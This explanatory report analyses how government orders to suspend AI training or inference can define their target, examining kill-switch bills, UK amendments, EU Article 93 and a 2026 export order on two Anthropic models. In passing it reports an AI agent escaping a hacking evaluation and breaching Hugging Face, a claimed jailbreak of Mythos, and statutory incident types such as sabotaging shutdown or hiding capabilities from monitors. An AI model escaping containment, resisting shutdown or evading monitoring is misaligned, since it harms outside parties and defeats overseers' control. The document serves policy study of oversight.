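# How a Government Order to Suspend AI Compute Can Name Its Target

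## What a suspension order is and what it can act on

A suspension order is a binding government instruction to stop specified AI training or use, for a time or until further notice. Its addressee is the person or company that must carry it out, and its target description is the wording that specifies what must stop. A very short order might read: "By 18:00 on 1 March, P1 must stop all computing for this customer and confirm in writing that it has done so." P1 is the addressee, and "all computing for this customer" is the target description, which presents most of the difficulty.

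The problem became practical in June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026). Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, thinks the kill switch that public debate tends to picture is misleading, because many actors control a modern AI system and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) similarly notes that a company can turn off individual servers, but a strong system runs across many of them. A drafter therefore has to know what the machines are, what runs on them and who can switch off which part.

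### How AI work sits on machines

An accelerator is a chip that does the heavy arithmetic AI requires. The usual kinds are the graphics processing unit (GPU), whose market Nvidia dominates, and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). One chip is far too slow for a large model, so engineers connect thousands over a fast network to form a cluster that can work on a single job.

Clusters are easy to confuse with the data centres that house them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, treats nearby buildings as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or facility operator. Its rule of thumb for "nearby" is less than 10 km. The buildings need not share a network, so one data centre can hold several clusters.

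These machines do two main kinds of work, training and inference. A model consists mostly of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine its output. In training, software runs examples through the model and adjusts the weights after each batch. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and most compute-intensive stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or TPUs, and lighter rounds of refinement follow. A training run is the computation that produces or further trains one model. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state. As long as somebody keeps that file, the run can resume from it after a crash or a suspension.

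Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or do a task. Running one copy takes far fewer accelerators than training did, and many copies can run in different places at once. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and a company or person that does so is a host. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies. People who have them also make derivatives by training the model a little further for a special purpose (fine-tuning), compressing it, or merging it with another.

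A model is also different from the product built around it. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Shutting down ChatGPT would leave other companies' products running on GPT-5, and withdrawing GPT-5 would leave ChatGPT with its other models. An order that uses the two names interchangeably is therefore unclear about which of them it suspends.

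### Who controls which layer

Crusoe, a data-centre developer, has been building the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI and Oracle, according to Fortune (2026). Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, as Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* records, but Oracle does not operate the facility. An order to cut the electricity and an order to withdraw the chips would therefore go to different companies. Fortune also reports that Crusoe is building two more "AI factory" buildings next door for Microsoft, so an order to close "the AI data centre in Abilene" would not make clear which buildings it covered.

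Such splits between developer and provider are common. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from providers, the companies that sell computing, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic has taken the full capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with over 220,000 GPUs. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, by contrast, belong to parent companies that own enormous amounts of hardware, so developer and provider are in the same corporate group.

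Whoever runs the building can cut the power, but cannot use the power switch to stop one tenant's job and leave the others running. The cloud provider has finer control. It can close a customer's account, the record under which the customer rents and pays for machines, or take particular machines away. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using this control for AI regulation, with providers restricting access for a customer or workload that breaks the rules. According to the paper, a provider has billing data and basic technical data on how its hardware is used, and from these it could probably tell large-scale training from inference and add up the compute. Without access to the customer's code and data, it cannot see what data goes into the training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. A provider may therefore know that a customer has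 kept 30,000 chips busy for three weeks without knowing which model the customer is training.

The developer knows that. It started the job, holds the checkpoints, and decides who gets the weights. It also has the most to lose from stopping, which is one reason an order should not depend on the developer alone.

Once a model is in use, the roles overlap further. Anthropic trains and serves its Claude models on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and over 100,000 customers run Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting out models. Amazon both supplies machines for training and distributes the finished product, so an order to Amazon would have to specify which of these activities must stop.

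AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools, add another point of control. Perez observes that a model's output becomes an action only when an ordinary program executes it. For example, a model asked to send an email outputs a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the email. Whoever controls that program can revoke its passwords or cut its connection, whatever the model outputs. This stops the agent's actions but does not affect the model itself.

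### An invented developer

Suppose a developer is training a model with 1 trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights) on 60,000 accelerators at three sites. Each accelerator does 5×10¹⁴ FLOP a second. Together they do 3×10¹⁹ FLOP a second, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 3.3 million seconds, or 39 days.

| Place | Accelerators | Share of the run | FLOP by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
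| Provider P1 | 30,000 | one half | 5.0×10²⁵ |
| Provider P2 | 20,000 | one third | 3.3×10²⁵ |
| The developer's own cluster | 10,000 | one sixth | 1.7×10²⁵ |

P1's site holds 100,000 accelerators. The developer rents 30,000 of them, and the other 70,000 serve 200 other customers, an average of 350 each. These customers are the developer's co-tenants, meaning their work runs on the same infrastructure as the target.

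The developer also has an earlier model on the market. It serves that model itself, and two cloud companies offer it to their clients. A smaller version has public weights and 400 known fine-tunes. There may be more, because people who fine-tune a downloaded model don't have to tell anyone.

None of this is large by the standards of late 2026. If the accelerators are about as powerful as Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick, P1's site would have been the biggest in the world in September 2024, when Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened, and Abilene now has ten times as much computing power. The 60,000-chip run would use between 3 and 4 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025 (1.74 million H100-equivalents). A developer with that much could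 probably replace P1's 30,000 accelerators with chips from elsewhere.

### Four candidate targets

A drafter who wants the invented developer's work to stop can aim at an account, a cluster, a training run or a model.

The account is the developer's customer relationship with P1, which P1 can find in its billing system within minutes. Closing it ends everything the developer rents there, including work that raises no concern, but leaves P2 and the developer's own machines running. "Account" can also mean the account of someone who uses the AI service. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Ted Lieu, uses the word this way. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop a system's inference, cut off user access, suspend a risky account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down. An order that refers only to "the account" could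 therefore mean either the service user's account or the developer's account with P1.

A cluster is a set of machines, such as the 30,000 accelerators that the developer rents at P1 or all 100,000 on the site. Its description stays accurate regardless of which job is running or who is paying, which makes it useful to a government that knows where something dangerous is happening but not who is behind it.

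The training run is the entire job, all 10²⁶ FLOP across three places. Only the developer sees all of it. A drafter can identify the run by the model it will produce or by a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which the order applies.

An order that targets a model covers a particular set of weights wherever anyone runs them. For the developer's earlier model, that includes the developer's own service and the two clouds. If the order extends to the smaller public version and its derivatives, it also covers an unknown number of hosts. The model still in training has no users yet and exists only in the machines' memory and in its checkpoints.

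Accounts and clusters, where the work happens, are easy to find, but the work can move out of them. Runs and models are the work itself and usually what the government fears, but they are harder to recognise from outside. Even an order against a model must eventually be applied to machines. The emergency measures listed in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), for example, include identifying the physical hardware a rogue system is running on.

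### Five tests for a target description

In judging any means of stopping a technology, Perez asks what can be stopped, at what site, by whom, how quickly and with what risk of collateral harm. Applied to the wording of an order, and with a question about proof added, this gives five tests:

1. Can the addressee recognise the target from what it knows?
2. Does the description cover everything the government means to stop?
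3. Does it cover little else?
4. Can the addressee carry it out in the time allowed?
5. Can somebody check afterwards that the thing stopped?

The answers depend as much on who receives the order as on its wording. "The run that will produce the 1-trillion-parameter model" is clear to the developer but nearly useless to P1. The time needed to comply depends on where the target is located. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates a shutdown as relatively straightforward while a system stays inside data centres, but much more difficult once it has spread across personal computers. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require the company to confirm that it has carried out an order, and the government to then verify this by audit, telemetry (the system's automatic usage data), on-site inspection or other forensic review. The government can verify compliance only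 if the order describes the target by something an inspector can observe.

A description can do very well on some of these tests and fail others badly. The bluntest order available against the invented developer would require P1 to disconnect its site from the grid and from its backup generators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this measure as highly feasible within a year and says outsiders could likely verify it from the site's power draw, perhaps with thermal imaging. P1 could not misunderstand the order or claim to need weeks to comply. But the paper also warns of harm to any important non-AI computing in the building, and the damage at P1 would go well beyond that. Of every 100 accelerators shut down, 70 are used for co-tenants' work, and 200 customers would lose their service.

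The order slows the run but does not stop it. Suppose it arrives on day 20, when a little over half the computing is done. The developer loads its latest checkpoint onto the 30,000 accelerators it still has, at P2 and in its own cluster, and continues at half speed, assuming its engineers can rearrange the job. The remaining work takes 37 days instead of 19. The order therefore delays the run by 18 days, while also cutting off 200 customers who have no part in the run.

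The drafter could instead name the run, as in "all training of the 1-trillion-parameter model, wherever it takes place". This covers all 60,000 accelerators and spares every co-tenant. But P1 cannot tell from its own records that the 30,000 busy chips belong to that run, so the order has to go to the developer, and the government has to rely on the developer's word that training has stopped.

Dividing the task between the developer, P1 and P2 avoids some of the weaknesses of each version: "The developer must stop the run and at once give P1 and P2 a list of the accelerators it occupies. P1 and P2 must withdraw those accelerators from the developer's use and report the number withdrawn." The developer can identify the run's accelerators, which P1 cannot do, and P1 can check the list against its own billing records. A list of 20,000 accelerators, for example, would not match the 30,000 that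 the developer rents.

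## Reading what laws and bills allow a government to stop

An official can order only what a law permits, so a drafter has to check that the order's target falls within the wording of that law. If a statute covers only models on the market, an order against a training run has no legal basis. In 2026 legislators in Washington and London proposed several new powers to stop AI, and one EU power took effect. These powers differ most in what they can be used to stop, which may be a system that a company already sells, a data centre, a model on the market, or "advanced AI development" in general.

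### A system already on sale

The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House bill (H.R. 9917), is the most detailed of the proposals. It would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. Two definitions determine which systems and companies this power would cover. "Covered technology" is an AI system whose development took computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A "covered entity" is a company that operates such technology, offers it to third parties through an interface or hosted service, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

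The bill sets its threshold in dollars, where other laws use FLOP, so whether a system is covered depends on the market price of computing. The invented developer's full run takes about 56 million accelerator-hours. The finished system is covered if those hours cost $2 each, for a total of $111 million, but not if they cost $1.50, for a total of $83 million. The bill also doesn't specify whether "developed" includes the computing used for failed experiments.

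The revenue test is similarly ambiguous, because the $500 million must come from "such technology". If each model counts separately, a model released in March 2027 would have no revenue for 2026, so its developer would stay outside the bill until January 2028. If all of a developer's covered systems count together, sales of earlier systems would bring the developer under the bill from the day the new model is released. The Secretary's rule would need to settle this before anyone relied on the test in an order.

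P1 falls outside the definition on either reading because it rents out machines but does not operate the developer's model or offer it to anyone. The Secretary therefore could not order it to do anything. The two cloud companies that offer the developer's earlier model would be covered if they earned enough from it.

Suspending particular access is the most precise of the four actions that a covered entity must be able to take. The other three are stopping inference, cutting off users and shutting down. Suspension applies to an "account, user, or use pattern" that the company or the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a serious incident, or of a breach of the law or the company's terms of service. A use pattern is a kind of conduct, so the Secretary would not need to know who was behind it. An order could suspend everyone who uses the model to scan other people's networks for weaknesses.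 The company would then need a filter that recognises such scanning, and security firms that scan networks for their clients might lose access too.

Before issuing an emergency order, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the head of national intelligence and conclude that a "covered incident" has taken place. The order must be proportionate and "may include" any of the four actions, so the Secretary could order something milder. Elsewhere the bill lists graduated measures for the Secretary to consider when writing the rules, such as disabling one capability, moving users to an earlier version or throttling the system's "compute allocation". This is the bill's only mention of taking computing away from a system, and the company that runs the system would have to do it.

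Once it receives an order, the company must act "as soon as practicable". It must preserve the model's weights and telemetry, tell operators and users about the order and how it may affect them, and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to rule. The order stays in force throughout, and the request counts as refused if the Secretary does not rule in time. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill gives no such rights to customers who lose the service.

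The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that barely meets the revenue test would owe a year of that revenue after 25 days. But a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it, and the bill makes no exception for emergency orders. A company whose shutdown mechanism failed when the Secretary needed it could argue that it owed nothing if it repaired the mechanism within that time.

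The sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, Lieu argues that powerful systems can go rogue or resist human intervention, and that the government needs clear authority to shut them down. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, adds that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can switch them off. This is a good argument for the duty to maintain a shutdown capability, which would apply before any emergency, because an order to stop inference achieves little if the company has never built the means to do it.

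Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers' plans for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what the switch turns off and when its use is justified. H.R. 9917 is fairly clear about who decides. The criticism is fair about what gets turned off, because the bill never defines "shut down", which could mean disconnecting the users, halting every copy of the model or switching off the machines. The bill's list of covered incidents addresses when an order is justified, but it has gaps.

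### Training runs and unreleased models

None of the four actions is stopping a training run. The Secretary might argue that shutting a system down includes ending the run that produces it, but an unfinished model is not covered technology until it meets the cost test. By day 20, the invented run has used 29 million accelerator-hours, or $58 million at $2 an hour, which is too little to meet the test. It meets the test on day 35, four days before the run ends.

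The Secretary would also need an incident. The bill lists four kinds:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a system's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

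All of these must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. The list does not include concern about what a run may produce, so even on day 35 a government would have no power under this bill to stop the invented run on the grounds that the finished model might be dangerous.

It is less clear whether the Secretary can act against a finished but unreleased model. The definition of covered technology depends only on the cost of computing, so it includes models that nobody outside the company has used. But a company becomes a covered entity by offering "such technology" to third parties. On a narrow reading, the Secretary can act only against the systems that the company offers. On a broad reading, a company that sells one large model is covered for all its large models, including unreleased ones.

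The event that preceded the bill shows why these readings matter. In July 2026 an AI agent built on OpenAI models escaped from an internal test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and that OpenAI had not released one of the models involved.

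OpenAI could therefore argue that the whole episode was structured testing. The Secretary could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. That reply is persuasive, but the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. According to the OpenAI statement that Roll Call quotes, the evaluation prompted models to pursue "advanced exploitation", so OpenAI could also say that the agent pursued the goal it was given and merely chose the wrong target.

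The Secretary probably has the better case, since an exclusion for tests makes little sense once outsiders suffer the damage. A company facing $20 million a day would still have good reason to go to court. One added sentence would remove most of the doubt: "A test ceases to be structured testing when the system gains access to a computer whose owner has not agreed to take part."

### Data centres and the systems inside them

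British proposals identify what to shut down by its data centre. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill deals with the security of the computer networks on which essential services depend. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tried to add a power to shut down AI through UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems "used or deployed by a data centre". In the Commons debate of 16 June, recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel noted that the UK government can regulate data centres based in the UK. Under such a power, a minister could order a data centre in London to shut down even if the developer using it were in California.

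NC12 has no cost or revenue test, and its definition of an AI system covers even an email spam filter. Its limits come from its definition of an emergency. A minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that the security or operation of an important network has been compromised, that an AI system deployed by a data centre caused or contributed to this, and that the result is a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risks include large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security and severe harm to human life.

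"Used or deployed" means made available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. A model still in training is available to neither, so it could not create the emergency. This undercuts an argument for the amendment from Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group Control AI. In a post quoted in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, Miotti said the amendment would also help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on UK soil. As drafted, it would help only once somebody had put the system into wide use or supplied it to an essential service.

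NC12 could still stop training indirectly. Suppose P1's site were in Britain and a chatbot that another customer runs there caused an emergency. The minister could close the whole data centre, which would shut off the developer's 30,000 accelerators along with every other customer's. If the minister ordered only the AI systems to stop, P1 would have to work out which of its 201 customers were running one, and its records may not show that.

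The amendment, NC12, covers preparation for a shutdown more thoroughly than the target. Operators of data centres used for AI would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure channel to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could reopen only once they had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. If ministers enforced these duties, for example by closing premises, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or order compensation. The amendment does not expressly provide the same remedy against the original shutdown direction, and the American bill provides no compensation.

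Eleven MPs from several parties sponsored NC12 alongside Sobel, but the government did not endorse it. By September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, was proposing similar powers in the House of Lords, again covering AI systems and data centres. He called them a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026). In the same article, Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supported the powers but thought they did not address Britain's dependence on foreign technology companies.

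The Cabinet Office, the department that leads on AI safety, rejected the idea. It told the BBC that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, likewise thought that cutting off access in an emergency would give people little protection against superintelligent systems built in the US.

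This objection is strong against an order that blocks British users from a model running abroad. It is much weaker against an order to close a British data centre being used for an attack, because the machines doing the damage are in Britain. The attacker may move to another country, but moving takes time and the new host may notice. The two halves of the proposal should therefore be judged separately, which the Cabinet Office did not do in its answer.

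UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a government plan for "vendor-related directions", which would let a minister tell an organisation that provides an essential service to stop using, disable or remove particular goods, services or facilities on national security grounds. The supplier could be anywhere in the world. For example, a power company might have to remove a foreign AI model from its control room.

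This kind of power is poorly suited to compute. P1 is the supplier and the developer is its customer, so a direction would tell the developer to stop using P1's machines on the theory that the machines were the risk, whereas in the invented example the risk comes from what the developer does with them. The plan is still a useful drafting model. Each direction would have to identify the person who must act, the supplier, the goods or services concerned, the starting time and a reasonable period for each required step. It would also have to give reasons, unless national security prevented this.

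In October the government added another amendment, this one on AI itself. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and says detailed regulations and consultation will follow. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere and require them to test their models, backed by sanctions. Inspection and testing could supply evidence for a suspension, but the power to require them does not let the government order one.

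### A model on the market, and development in general

Article 93 of the EU AI Act targets the model. It lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The provider is the company that places the model on the market, usually its developer, and not a company that rents out computing. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office may first hold talks with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments offered there binding.

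Article 93 applies to the hypothetical developer's earlier, smaller model if that model is on the EU market. It does not apply to the training run, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development that are not yet on the market. The remedy is also uncertain, because the Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems, the products built around models, but not for models themselves. It is unclear what recalling the smaller model would involve when its weights are public and other people have already fine-tuned it 400 times.

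Only one of the proposals directly targets training. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency has set up rules and a review process. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's summary does not define "advanced AI development."

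A ban and a general pause would bind everyone, so nobody would have to address an order to the invented developer. The developer would have to decide for itself whether its training run was covered. If it decided wrongly, the company could be dissolved (the "corporate death penalty") and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. On day 20 it could not measure what the finished model would be able to do, and P1 would know even less. Such penalties would probably make cautious companies stop well before reaching what the law prohibits, which may be what the sponsors want, but an official would have to settle what "advanced" means before enforcing the pause against a particular cluster. The new agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act requires a company to preserve the weights.

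### What is in force in December 2026

| Text | Object | Who must act | Could it stop the invented run on day 20? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI systems from companies that sell them | The company operating and selling the system | No | In a House committee |
| NC12 and the similar Lords proposal | Data centres and AI systems deployed by them | Chiefly data-centre operators | Only by closing a whole site after an emergency caused by another system | Opposed by the government |
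| EU AI Act, Article 93 | General-purpose models on the EU market | The company that placed the model on the market | No | In force |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and "advanced AI development" | Every developer | Probably, depending on the definition of "advanced" | Introduced, not law |

The Commission has been able to use Article 93 since 2 August 2026. In the US, H.R. 9917 was still before the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, Broadband Breakfast reports. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when all unpassed bills lapse. If it doesn't pass, he could reintroduce it from a stronger position, because House Democrats have elected him to their leadership and will hold the majority. The British bill is closer to becoming law, but it is unlikely to include a shutdown power because the government opposes one.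 According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill returns to the Lords on 7 December.

So none of these texts currently gives a government the power to order a provider to cut off AI compute. A government that wanted P1's 30,000 accelerators turned off tomorrow would have to adapt a law written for something else. The US did this in June 2026, when it used export controls against two Anthropic models, though that order restricted who could use the models and did not cover the machines. Sanctions can forbid a provider from dealing with a named customer. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows temporary regulations that prohibit specified activities in an emergency, and ministers could try to apply them to a data centre. Any of these might work, but the provider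 could reasonably ask a court whether the legislature had meant the law to be used this way.

If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act in its current form, an order against the hypothetical developer could cover only the system it sells. The order might read: "Under section 2220F(c) of the Homeland Security Act, the Secretary has determined that on 12 February the developer's earlier model interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down. The developer must stop all inference of that model on the services it operates, preserve the model's weights and telemetry, and confirm to the Secretary that it has done so." The two cloud companies would need separate orders, if they are covered entities at all. Under this order, the training run would continue on all 60,000 accelerators.

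## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending software. Three days later the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give either version to any foreign person. In response, Anthropic switched both off for every customer.

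The order applied to access, not compute, so Anthropic could use the same accelerators for other work. It is still useful to a drafter because Anthropic had to work out quickly what a few words in it covered.

### An "is-informed" letter

The order was an "is-informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, uses these letters to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter goes to the seller, whereas BIS's public Entity List names foreign parties. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

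BIS can issue these letters quickly because it does not have to consult the public first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). That means nobody outside Commerce had to check the wording.

News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter's main sentence. Anthropic had to apply for a licence, "until further notice", before sending "the Mythos or Fable models" anywhere in the world or giving a "foreign person" access to them, even inside the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

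He cited two legal grounds, the first being a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, including "by informing a person that a license is required". Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an export control expert told Reuters Commerce had never used this power before. According to the text on GovInfo, the power applies to technology that the government has already identified through a process with a notice and comment period. Whether Commerce had done this for AI models became one of the disputed points.

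The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. As BIS publishes it, the section lets the bureau require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up in a military-intelligence use in China, Russia or several other listed countries. It defines that use as developing, operating or maintaining certain military items in support of an intelligence arm of the armed forces.

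Commerce thus used a rule about a few countries' military intelligence to impose a requirement that covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented, though the law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the worry some factual support. Commerce could answer that the listed countries can get access through third countries. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that US officials worried about partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecoms company. That risk justifies looking beyond the listed countries, but it hardly justifies including every foreign customer of a consumer product.

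### Who lost access

The order named two models and restricted access to them based on where users were and whether they were "foreign persons". The rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so a Canadian engineer in Chicago on a work visa would have counted. An American on holiday in Paris would not have been a foreign person, but the order would still have applied because Paris is outside the United States. Under the letter's terms, Anthropic could have kept serving US citizens and permanent residents inside the country.

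Anthropic stopped serving them too. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday and took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Outlook Business reports that the company said it had roughly 90 minutes to comply. An IP address indicates a user's approximate location but not their nationality, which Anthropic had no reliable way to check in real time. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

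Even a passport check at login would have missed some users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that much of the traffic comes from other companies' software, which calls the model through an API. An American firm's sales tool may pass on requests from the firm's staff in Germany, and Anthropic would see only the firm's account.

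This explanation is convincing for Fable 5 but weaker for Mythos 5. Anthropic knew Mythos 5's few partners by name, although each partner would have had to keep its own non-citizen staff away from the model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, allows that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. A company that thinks an order is wrong has little reason to look for the narrowest way to obey it.

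Lutnick addressed his letter only to Anthropic, but the models also disappeared from the cloud platforms that resell them. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, it still had to re-enable access on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, where the model returned soon after. The letter therefore affected the copies on those clouds through Anthropic's control over its distributors. If a cloud company had insisted on serving the models, Commerce would probably have had to send it a separate letter.

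The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) warned that restricting them might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available to everyone.

### What "Mythos" meant

Anthropic had more than one model called Mythos. It shared the first, Mythos Preview, with a limited group of companies and institutions in April (Fortune, 2026). By June roughly 200 organisations had it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The phrase "the Mythos or Fable models" could easily include this earlier version, and the plural could even cover a Mythos model that Anthropic had not yet built.

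The letter also described its target more narrowly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes it as placing the requirement on "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". The looser phrase was probably shorthand for these two, which would leave the Preview out.

Later events fit that reading but do not prove it. Cisco and the security company Dragos confirmed that they still had Mythos Preview after the order. Anthropic may have concluded that the order did not cover the Preview, or it may have treated the Preview as covered and kept it on for American organisations, since 200 known customers are far easier to sort than hundreds of millions. The Next Web favours something like the second explanation, noting that access followed the export rule. A version number in the order's main sentence would have removed the doubt.

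### From nationality to a list of names

Lutnick's second letter, dated 26 June, was worded more carefully. It referred to "the Covered Models", apparently meaning Mythos 5 and Fable 5 together, but lifted the licence requirement only for "the Claude Mythos 5 Model". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that this applied to the entities in an Annex A, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor reports that there were more than 100 institutions, all in the US. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

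American institutions needed an exemption from the rule about foreigners so that their foreign staff could use the models. Once Commerce had granted it, Anthropic could serve a whole organisation without checking each user's nationality. It had no way to do that for hundreds of millions of users, but it could check a customer's name against a list of exempt organisations.

Because of the precise wording, for four days a foreign engineer at Anthropic could work on Mythos 5 without a licence but needed one for Fable 5, which is the same model with more safeguards. If the first letter also covered Mythos Preview, the exemption did not lift the licence requirement for that model.

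On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls. His third letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), returned to the phrase "the Mythos or Fable models". This time the loose phrase was the right choice, because it matched the wording that had imposed the requirement and so lifted the whole requirement, whatever it covered.

| Letter | Models it applied to | Who could have them without a licence |
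|---|---|---|
| 12 June | "the Mythos or Fable models" | US citizens, permanent residents and US entities, inside the US |
| 26 June | "the Claude Mythos 5 Model" | Also the organisations in Annex A and their foreign staff, and Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June | "the Mythos or Fable models" | Everyone |

### Whether the danger justified the order

The first letter mentioned the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave no supporting facts. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. The official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser quoted by Rozenshtein, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting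 a consumer product before safety.

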